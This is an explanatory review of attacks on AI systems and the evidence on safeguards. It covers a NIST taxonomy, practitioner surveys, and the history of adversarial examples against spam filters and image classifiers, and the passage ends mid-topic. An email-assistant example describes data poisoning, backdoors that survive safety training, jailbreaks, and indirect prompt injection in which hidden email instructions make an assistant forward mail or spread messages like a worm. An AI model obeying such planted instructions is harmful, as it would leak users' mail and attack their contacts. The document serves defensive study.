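# Safeguards for AI systems against attack: how they developed, and the evidence on whether they work

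## How AI systems are attacked and where safeguards can sit

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of how to withstand them. It overlaps with ordinary computer security, but someone attacking an AI model may not need to exploit a mistake in the code or steal a password, as someone breaking into a mail server would. A well-chosen message, a slightly altered image or some documents planted in the training data can make the model misbehave while all the software around it runs correctly. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system behaving as intended when someone tries to subvert it.

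Attackers targeted spam filters as early as 2004. They now also target chatbots and agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email, a browser or a code runner. For years developers added protection late or not at all, and researchers found that it was still an afterthought in 2021. Some developers now let protection shape how they train, build and release their systems, but the evidence on whether their safeguards work is uneven.

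### What training does to a model

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters (or weights). These start out more or less random, and the output is useless. The training program feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the right answer, computes a number for the size of the error (the loss), and shifts the parameters a little to make the loss smaller. After enough rounds, the function also gives good answers on examples that were not in the training data. A spam filter learns this way from emails that people have labelled. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in text from the internet.

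A model trained on internet text learns some things its developer would rather it had not, so developers then fine-tune it. People write good answers for the model to imitate. Others compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training steers the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage, but the model may still have the abilities needed to fulfil them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that attackers can target fine-tuning itself to try to restore harmful abilities.

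A language model is harder to inspect than ordinary software. In a mail program, a rule against forwarding confidential messages is written in code, which an auditor can read to work out when the rule applies. In a language model, whatever serves as the rule is spread over billions of parameters that were learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Publishing those parameters therefore does much less for security than publishing a program's source code. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to find vulnerabilities in a model's parameters in the way they can often audit open-source software. Researchers have begun to look inside models for signs of planted behaviour, but developers still learn what a model will do mostly by testing it, and they can test only a small fraction of what people might type.

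### One email assistant, from data to use

A company might build an email assistant for offices that sorts and summarises incoming mail, drafts replies, and sends or forwards messages on request.

An attacker can target an AI assistant before it is built by planting material in the training data to change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. Large datasets often circulate as lists of web addresses, without the content, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the old pages with new text. The planted text might create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in an email. One check against this takes little effort. The dataset's publisher also publishes a cryptographic hash of each item (a short fingerprint computed from its content), and the company training the model discards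 every download whose fingerprint differs. This catches pages that someone changed after the publisher took the fingerprint, but not pages that were already malicious. Vassilev and colleagues concede that filtering those out of a huge collection is very difficult.

The company most likely adapts another developer's model instead of pre-training its own. The backdoor may then arrive inside the model file, and researchers have found backdoors that persist through later fine-tuning and even extra safety training. The file can also run hostile code when someone loads it. The 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from the British and American cyber security agencies (NCSC and CISA) and their partners abroad, advise scanning third-party models and isolating them like any other untrusted code.

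Developers can also add safeguards during training. In adversarial training, they train a model on attacks paired with the right responses, so that it learns to withstand such attacks. They can also train the assistant to rank its sources of instruction, so that the company's rules outrank the user's requests and both outrank anything in an incoming email.

Once the assistant is in use, three different people might attack it. A fraudster who wants a phishing email to get past the model that sorts the mail changes a few words or blurs a logo until the model classifies the email as harmless. The altered email is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A dishonest employee wants the assistant to write phishing emails, which it normally refuses to do, and looks for a wording that gets round the refusal, known as a jailbreak. An outsider with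 no account uses prompt injection, sending the office an ordinary-looking message that contains hidden instructions for the assistant. The instructions might tell the assistant to forward certain emails to the attacker or, in another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, to send similar malicious messages to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm.

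Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as a single run of text. A company's rules, a user's request and a stranger's email all arrive together, and nothing in the format reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are only material to summarise. Database software had a similar problem for decades, because it could mistake data for commands.

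At this stage the company can install safeguard classifiers, which are separate models or small detectors that screen requests and answers. It can limit what the assistant may do, for instance by requiring the user's confirmation before any message leaves the office. It can also restrict access by checking customers' identities, capping the number of queries, watching the logs and closing the accounts of people who keep attempting jailbreaks. Such restrictions also hinder legitimate uses.

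Most of these controls no longer apply if the attacker has a copy of the model. If the assistant's model is open-weight, anyone can download it, train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, and run the result on a private machine without the company's classifiers. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives attackers a more limited way to remove refusals, though the developer can still screen the training data and monitor how customers use the resulting model.

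### Goal, access, knowledge and stage

The attackers in the example have different goals and starting points. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by whether the system is predictive, like the mail filter, or generative, like the assistant. They then sort them by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens.

Attackers may target availability, for example with an email that sends the assistant off on a long and pointless task. They may also target integrity, by making it give a false summary, or privacy, by making it leak mail. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker tries to make the system produce what its owner has forbidden. The victim of the first three kinds of attack is often the user, whereas in misuse the user is the attacker and the potential victims are third parties.

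Access means what the attacker can control or use. The poisoner controls some training data, and the dishonest employee can send queries. The outsider controls only a resource the assistant will read, which is why Vassilev and colleagues call this attack *indirect* prompt injection. Someone with the model file controls the parameters.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between. Real attackers seldom have white-box knowledge of a commercial product, but testers assume it to find the worst case. Secrecy also gives limited protection because attacks often transfer from one model to another. An attacker can develop an attack on an open-weight model, whose parameters are visible, and then try it on a closed one.

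Attacks can take place during training or deployment. Backdoor attacks usually span both, because someone must plant the behaviour during training and someone must then present the trigger during deployment.

The taxonomy is useful to defenders because it makes them state security claims specifically enough to test. "The assistant does not forward mail on the instructions of an outsider who can only send it messages" is a more useful claim than "The assistant resists attack." The taxonomy leaves out conventional break-ins, which can compromise the same assistant, and it describes what attackers can do without measuring how often they do it.

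### Parts added later and security in the structure

Suppose customers discover the forwarding attack after the assistant goes on sale. The quickest remedy is a classifier that screens incoming mail for hidden instructions, which the company can install in days without changing the rest of the system. But the classifier is itself a model, and an attacker can look for wordings it fails to detect. Vassilev and colleagues add that such detectors may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard, in which case the classifier provides much less extra protection than it appears to.

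The company could instead rebuild the assistant with two models. The first reads outside email but has no tools, and it can pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a proposed meeting date. The second can send and forward messages but never receives the text of an outside email. A hidden instruction may still corrupt the date, but it cannot make the assistant forward the mailbox, however it is worded, because the model that reads it has no tools and the fields have no room for an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues explain that builders of such systems assume a model will produce malicious output when it receives malicious input, and design the system to limit the harm. The rebuilt assistant is less useful, because it can no longer carry out a request like "do whatever Anna asks in her email".

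This is the idea of security by design, although official documents use the phrase more broadly. NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, and its partner agencies apply it to products "built in a way that reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. For CISA, the American agency, it also means that a company's management makes customer security a core business goal before development begins. Lindy Cameron, then head of Britain's NCSC, said security should not be "a postscript to development", TechRepublic reported. In their advice on AI, the British NCSC and CISA ask developers to restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger and to apply least privilege, the old security rule that each user or component gets only the permissions its job requires. They acknowledge that this takes significant resources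 but argue that it prevents costly redesigns later.

A company can meet much of the managerial definition of "secure by design" and still sell an assistant whose only defence against prompt injection is a classifier. The narrower, structural definition is more useful for judging evidence. Under it, a system is secure by design if its security follows from how it is built and does not depend on parts added later. Some safeguards are hard to classify this way. Adversarial training changes the model itself early in development but only teaches it a tendency that some unforeseen input may defeat, while a permission limit can rule out a whole class of harm even when it is added late.

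### Measuring whether a safeguard works

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made, because one success is enough to do harm such as stealing a mailbox. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better.

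A safeguard that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. If the office assistant handles 200,000 harmless requests a day, a false refusal rate of 0.5 per cent means 1,000 of them are blocked daily, and pressure from annoyed users will tempt the company to loosen the safeguard. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers measure security and its drawbacks together. If a new defence stops more attacks than an old one but also hurts ordinary performance more, researchers must decide how much weight to give security and performance before they can call it an improvement.

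A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, and it lets people compare products. But the developer may have trained the defence on the same list, and real attackers can use attacks that aren't on it. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned to beat the particular defence being tested. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try seriously to break it themselves, because many past defences did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. This work is slow, though, and the result depends on the testers' skill and patience, so a more skilled attacker may still break a safeguard that they could not.

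The distinction rests on the difference between average and worst-case loss. Let θ be the model's parameters, x an input, y the right answer and L the loss. Training chooses θ to make the average of L(θ, x, y) small over many ordinary examples. To make an adversarial example, an attacker holds θ fixed and looks for a change δ, no bigger than some limit ε, that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) large. A model can have a very low average loss even if such a δ exists for almost every input.

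The same holds for the mail filter. Suppose it catches 99.9 per cent of phishing emails in a test. If the misses were random, a fraudster would get about one message in a thousand through. But the missed emails may share a feature, and a fraudster who discovers it can use it in every message. The filter would then stop almost none of this fraudster's emails, even though its score on last year's phishing emails would be unchanged. A high average score therefore doesn't guarantee protection, but testing is still worthwhile because it can close many routes of attack and make attacks take more effort than most attackers will put in.

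Tests are only one source of evidence about safeguards, and the other sources have blind spots in different places.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | What organisations report doing, or what researchers have studied | Whether the measures withstand an attack |
| Laboratory experiment | Whether a particular attack beats a particular safeguard under known conditions | How the safeguard fares against attacks nobody tried, or inside a full product |
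| Mathematical proof | That no attack within a stated limit can succeed, or that no defence of a certain type can | Anything about attacks beyond the limit, or systems that do not fit the assumptions |
| Contest or independent test | What skilled outsiders achieve in a fixed time | That the safeguard will hold against people with more time or newer methods |
| Incident | That an attack works on a system in real use, and what harm follows | How common such attacks are, since many go unnoticed or unreported |
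| Written requirement | What a law, a standard or a company's own policy obliges developers to do | Whether developers comply, and whether compliance stops attackers |

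## What surveys say about security as an afterthought

The description of AI security as an afterthought comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up to advise on AI and national defence. The commission wrote in *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* (2021) that, with rare exceptions, protection had been "an afterthought in engineering and fielding AI systems", and that investment in research had been inadequate. Its one supporting figure came from a then-recent survey, in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

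The number and the wording both match *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), for which Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations. Its results differ slightly from the Commission's summary. Three organisations said they secured their machine learning systems and 22 said they did not. The remaining three, all government bodies, gave no usable answer. The sample included only four government bodies, so the study provides almost no evidence about the national security agencies that the Commission was worried about.

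Three out of 25 is 12 per cent, but even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie between about 3 and 31 per cent. Kumar and colleagues also warn that their sample may not be representative. It left out startups and leaned towards security-sensitive fields in the United States and Europe. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity and five in healthcare, and 18 had more than 1,000 employees. Organisations like these are likely to be better protected than most, so the low figure probably doesn't come from picking careless ones.

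### Why the 28 organisations had done so little

At each organisation, the interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They asked how the organisation built its systems, whether it secured them, and which attack from a list would hurt it most. Ten organisations chose data poisoning. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse.

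All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. They put ordinary break-ins first. One security analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Few people knew enough to act anyway, since only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of the subject.

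Many also believed that someone else had dealt with security. Security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular free toolkits, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, had already withstood serious attacks because large companies had released them. One respondent used an online machine learning service and expected the provider to make it robust. Of the 28 organisations, 26 built their systems with such a toolkit or service, so nearly all of them could be exposed if they were wrong about the supplier's security.

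### What practitioners knew and what had happened to them

In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed individual practitioners online from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 finished the questionnaire, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. The questionnaire named and briefly explained four attacks, including data poisoning and evasion (the use of adversarial examples). Twenty-four per cent of participants had heard of none of the four.

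Yet 65 per cent of participants called the security of their models important or very important. These people knew no more about attacks and defences than the others did. The correlation between participants' ratings of security's importance and their awareness scores was only 0.07, compared with 0.36 between years of work with machine learning and awareness. Participants knew from the introduction that the study concerned security and privacy, so it probably attracted people who already cared about these topics and encouraged them to call security important. The wider profession may well have known less.

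Whether this ignorance did any harm depends on how often attacks happened. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3 per cent) said yes. When the researchers read the 24 descriptions, they found that nine were blank or too vague to classify, six concerned data breaches, and four concerned ordinary security incidents, such as criminals using company computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other five, or 3.6 per cent of the sample, described attacks on machine learning itself.

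Even these five are doubtful. One involved job applicants who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. Two concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Another vaguely described models retrained to give false outputs. The most detailed came from a company whose partner had hired people to label training data. Some of them stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would take their jobs.

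Grosse and colleagues also included an invented attack in the questionnaire, in which a pattern in the training data deletes a model that nobody has trained yet. Participants rated it well below the real attacks on average, but some still reported high concern about it, so ratings of concern in such surveys are partly guesswork. The participants were fairly well informed, since the researchers had recruited them through their own contacts and online groups, including one devoted to a software toolbox for defending models.

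Organisations had more protective measures if they had already experienced a circumvention, thought an attack likely, or had used models in production for longer. Their size made no significant difference. This pattern would be consistent with companies adding protection after a circumvention, although companies with more measures may also notice more circumventions. The measures included documentation and incident response plans, which are useful but do not make a model harder to fool.

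### Reasons for leaving defences out

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, looked for the reasons behind these results. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers from the freelancing site Upwork. Their advertisement did not mention security, which avoided the self-selection in the earlier questionnaire. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented any defence against it.

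The participants' work had not required them to learn about attacks on machine learning. Their companies' security training covered passwords and phishing, and their online courses in machine learning left attacks out. Several had come across the subject only by chance, in a podcast or on social media. Others were misinformed. An attacker can develop adversarial examples just by sending queries to a model, but one participant, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's own systems to use them.

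People who understood the risk still had little reason to act on it. Companies had seldom made anyone responsible for a model's security, and participants disagreed about whether the job belonged to the security team, the web developers or the company's owner. Deadlines were short, and specialists were expensive. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and a participant who worked on financial predictions for a bank said the bank would not accept this because errors cost it money. No participant knew of a ready-made defence, though several said they would look for one in the software they already used.

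The interviewers set out to find obstacles rather than count them, so the results from these 21 people are weak evidence of how common each obstacle is. Earlier interviews also suggest that simply counting defences can mislead. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), eight of 15 practitioners mentioned a measure that protects against attacks on machine learning. They had often built it in as a normal part of preparing data or models and did not think of it as security, so someone who asked them only about security might have recorded no defences.

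Some companies may also have had good reason to go without defences. Several people Mink and colleagues interviewed built sales or financial forecasts from company records, which an outsider might have no practical way to alter. The most common reason practitioners gave Grosse and colleagues for dismissing data poisoning was that nobody outside could reach the training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) gives this some support, suggesting that practitioners worry little because their companies give outsiders little access to their models. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an email assistant, which reads text from strangers all day, or excuse the company that sold access to its models and misunderstood the attack. And since none of the participants in the Upwork interviews monitored their models for attacks, a lack of known incidents was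 weak evidence that the models were safe.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had come across vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. About two thirds thought the main drawback of security measures would be lower accuracy, which fits the story about the bank. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. That is plausible, but the researchers ran six such tests on 12 people, and the results for security would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. In the academic half of the study, 15 students tried two hacking exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. More of them saw a connection between machine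 learning and security afterwards. The study is a reasonable trial of a teaching method, but despite its date it can't show what companies were doing in 2026.

### The rise from 37 to 64 per cent

Much larger surveys point to a change. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 per cent in the 2025 edition.

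The 64 per cent consists of 40 per cent that review their tools periodically and 24 per cent that assess them once. A single assessment can go out of date quickly, because the supplier may replace the model, staff may connect the tool to their email, or someone may publish a new jailbreak. But even the 40 per cent with periodic reviews is slightly more than the share that had any process a year earlier.

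The World Economic Forum's newer figure comes from 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, surveyed between 25 August and 1 October 2025. They included 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) drew on 321 qualified respondents, surveyed in September and October 2024. If both groups had been random samples, the margin of error on the 27-point rise would be about six points, so chance would not plausibly explain it. But the Forum does not describe either group as a random sample, and a different mix of organisations could produce a rise without any organisation changing its practice.

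Suppose that 80 per cent of large organisations and 30 per cent of small ones had a process in both years. For a change in the mix to account for the whole increase, the share of large organisations in the sample would have to grow from 14 to 68 per cent. A shift that large seems unlikely, so at least some of the rise is probably real.

The 12 per cent from 2020 and the 64 per cent from 2025 come from different questions, so they don't show a rise. Kumar and colleagues asked people who built and guarded machine learning systems whether they secured them. The Forum asked mostly senior managers whether their organisation had a process for checking tools, many of which it presumably bought from someone else. One company could answer yes to the second question and no to the first. For example, a firm that buys an email assistant may study the supplier's contract, confirm where the mail is stored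 and approve the purchase. It can then truthfully report a process even if nobody has tried to make the assistant forward a mailbox to a stranger.

Some evidence suggests that such reviews are common. In a World Economic Forum survey, more respondents named data leaks as their leading concern about generative AI (34 per cent) than attackers' growing capabilities (29 per cent), and checking how data is handled is a natural response to concern about leaks. Mink and colleagues found that security teams had inspected some participants' systems and tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure, but only one participant had tested a model against adversarial attacks before release. A manager at one of the other companies could honestly have answered yes to the Forum's question.

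The surveys do provide evidence that procedures have changed. In 2020 most of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to give anyone the job of protecting their models. By autumn 2025 most of the Forum's respondents said their organisation checked AI tools before using them, though about a third still had no process. This progress is worthwhile because unclear responsibility was one of the main reasons practitioners gave for leaving models undefended. But customers usually begin reviewing a tool after the developer has finished it. They can reject the tool, restrict what it may do or demand changes, but the developer has already decided how to train the model and what to connect it to.

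## Laboratory attacks and defences for spam filters and image classifiers

Finding out whether an attacker could fool a model takes an experiment, and researchers ran some of the first ones on spam filters.

Spam filters in the early 2000s learned from word counts. For each word in a message, a filter divided the word's frequency in past spam by its frequency in past legitimate mail, and added the logarithm of that ratio to the message's score. If "free" appears in 20 per cent of spam and 2 per cent of legitimate mail, it adds ln(20/2), or about 2.3. If "seminar" appears in 1 per cent of spam and 20 per cent of legitimate mail, it adds ln(1/20), or about −3.0. A spammer can therefore more than offset "free" by adding "seminar" to the message.

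In August 2003 this weakness did not seem to matter much. Paul Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, wrote that filters were winning and that his own still caught more than 99.7 per cent of spam. He saw only two ways to get past such a filter, adding more innocent words or using fewer suspicious ones, and spammers were trying both without success.

A few months later John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, showed how to choose the innocent words. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times and added a fixed number of random words to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned which words helped. The method depends on knowing which copies got through, and a spammer usually can't see the recipient's inbox to find out.

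*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the contest between spammer and filter as a game with explicit costs. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that will get a message through, and makes them if they cost less than the delivery is worth. In one test, the value of a delivery was set equal to the cost of adding 20 words. The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the spammer had added words.

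Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for spammers' disguises. When a message looks innocent, the filter identifies which spam messages could have been altered to produce it, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. It missed 93 of the disguised messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the new filter missed 164 messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

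These are large improvements, but the test was not adaptive, because the spammer had designed the disguises to beat the ordinary filter and did not know that a new one had replaced it. In the version with added words, the researchers also let both sides keep responding to each other, and neither settled on a strategy. The filter learned to treat the added words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then stopped treating them as suspicious, and they became useful to the spammer again.

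Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the spammer knew every detail of the original filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could work out. They devised efficient ways to learn enough about a filter of this kind to attack it, and showed that these methods worked on real spam data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Marco Barreno and colleagues, 2006) addressed machine learning in general and set out a broad taxonomy of attacks. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalled that filter authors had once expected learning filters to deal with spammers for them, and complained that the work had become a "cat and mouse game".

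### How small changes add up

Word-count filters are linear, so each word shifts the score by a fixed amount, whatever else the message contains. Many researchers hoped that more complicated models, such as neural networks, would be harder to fool. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues, and separately Christian Szegedy and colleagues, published attacks that undermined this hope. Szegedy's group found that changes to an image too faint for people to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer.

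Both attacks used the gradient, which gives, for each pixel of an image, how fast the loss would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. The attacker changes the pixel values in the directions that increase the loss.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues reduced this to a single step in 2014, called the fast gradient sign method. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss L with respect to the i-th input. For a small change δ,

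L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

If the attacker may move each input by at most ε, each term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the altered image

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the whole gradient and "sign" turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0. The loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values.

A linear example shows why such small changes matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against changes chosen by an attacker. Images also give the attacker many inputs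 to change, since even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly over short distances. Where they don't, the gradient at the starting image becomes misleading as the attack moves away from it. A stronger attack takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

### Training against the attack

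The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in this case on altered images with their correct labels. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues framed it as a min-max problem, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write in essentially this form:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

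The inner loop does the maximisation. In the version Bartoldson and colleagues use, the program starts from a small random change to the image and calculates the gradient. It shifts each pixel value by 2/255 of the full brightness range in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has moved more than 8/255 from the original, about 3 per cent of the range, the program pulls it back to that limit. After ten such steps, the outer loop adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered image, and the process repeats with other images.

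A ten-step search usually finds a damaging change to the input, but not necessarily the worst one. Adversarial training therefore provides no proof of robustness, unlike randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of the input.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step inner loop makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as usual. Single-step training takes less but risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to withstand the single-step attack and suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that failed in this way about half the time. With an added guard, all four runs avoided the failure, and the models classified about 50 per cent of attacked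 images correctly. Four runs are weak evidence, because a method that fails half the time would still succeed four times in a row once in 16 attempts. Only multi-step training did better in the comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) examined models for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats and ships. Adversarially trained models classified between 82 and 94 per cent of unaltered images correctly, against 99.44 per cent for an undefended reference model. Part of that gap comes from differences in the models' designs, but a substantial gap remained between defended and undefended models of the same design.

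The loss of accuracy on ordinary images can be fairly small. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, an undefended network of one common design scores 94.78 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the best defended network of that design scores 92.16 per cent. But the defended network makes about 50 per cent more mistakes, and it was trained on 20 million extra synthetic images. Errors cost the bank in the Upwork interviews money, so it might still have refused such a network.

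### Why so many defences failed

Researchers proposed many other defences, often with excellent test results, but attackers broke many of them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, is an early example. It trains one network to copy the graded probabilities that another network gives, and the finished network's answers are extremely confident. If its internal score for the right class exceeds all the others by 200, the slopes of the loss shrink to the order of 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel according to the sign of its slope, so it leaves the image unchanged when the slopes are zero, and a tester may conclude that the defence has worked. Nicholas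 Carlini and David Wagner broke the defence by using the slopes of the internal scores, which had not vanished.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner broke ten more defences, which tried to detect altered images. These defences had seemed to work because the original tests mostly used images designed to fool only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner looked for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector.

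Anish Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that many new defences, like distillation, hid the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round pixel values before classifying an image. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a standard attack gets no direction to follow. An attacker can overcome this by rounding as usual when running the model but skipping that step when calculating the gradient. If a defence relies on random changes to the image, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Carlini and colleagues credit this study with breaking eight defences.

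By 2020 designers knew that they should attack their own defences, and many tried. Florian Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defences whose designers had attempted adaptive tests, in which the attack is tailored to the defence. Often the designers had modified a standard attack but had not aimed it at the part of the system that provided the protection. Tramèr's group studied how each defence worked and built an attack to suit it. They found no single method that would have broken all thirteen.

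Carlini was involved in all of these attacks, so he is not a neutral source, but anyone with the model can check whether an altered image fools it. A more serious limitation is that the thirty failures don't show what share of all published defences would fail. Carlini and colleagues explain that academics seldom regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attackers publish breaks in batches and may never examine many other defences. The failures do show that passing the designers' own tests was weak evidence that a defence worked.

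RobustBench was a response to this problem. It tests each defence against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. It discourages defences that use randomness or an internal search, warning that, unless they come with a proof, they often only make gradient-based attacks harder. Four published defences score below 2 per cent on its CIFAR-10 table, including two from different major conferences.

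A fixed set of attacks can still overstate a defence's robustness, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced for each defence. A defence called MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack that worked around its hidden gradients reduced its accuracy to 73.10 per cent. Another defence's accuracy fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers used images altered to fool the model it was built on.

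### Progress since 2020

Adversarial training has lasted better than most of its rivals. Madry's model scores 44.04 per cent on the CIFAR-10 table, and the best model scores 73.71 per cent while classifying 93.68 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the best model in 2024. It still held first place in April 2026, but the table had no entries from after 2024, so the lack of progress may partly reflect fading interest. On a similar collection with 100 classes, the best score on RobustBench is only 42.66 per cent.

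Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted curves to the results, and found that accuracy under attack should level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimated at roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end AI chips. Their best model needed a little over 10²¹. A billionfold extrapolation is not a precise forecast, but this one would have to be wrong by a very large factor for more computing power alone to be a practical solution.

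They also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy on attacked images is also around 90 per cent, because in roughly a tenth of cases the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The best model scored 73.71 per cent, so its shortfall is closer to 16 percentage points than to the 26 measured against a perfect score. However, the attack used the network's gradient to choose the changes, and nobody can calculate a person's gradient, so the 90 per cent is not a worst-case score for human vision in the way that 73.71 per cent is for the network.

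Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still consider networks far less robust than people, and offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a chosen class, such as "cat", with more than 90 per cent confidence. They repeated this to estimate the number of independent directions in which such images vary. The estimate for an undefended CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class varied in only about ten. If the images that a network labels "cat" spread through almost the whole space, any picture of a dog is close to one of them.

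Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, as this explanation predicts, but even in the most robust networks the dimension of the classes was far from the figure for photographs. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference from human vision, because the researchers measured only ordinary photographs, and people also recognise cats in drawings, bad prints and heavily tinted pictures. The correlation does not show whether reducing the number of dimensions would by itself make a network robust.

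Attacks have become easier to automate. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break published defences when given the paper and code. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code, but could get the code from only 46 papers to run. Those papers gave them 51 research implementations, and they added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

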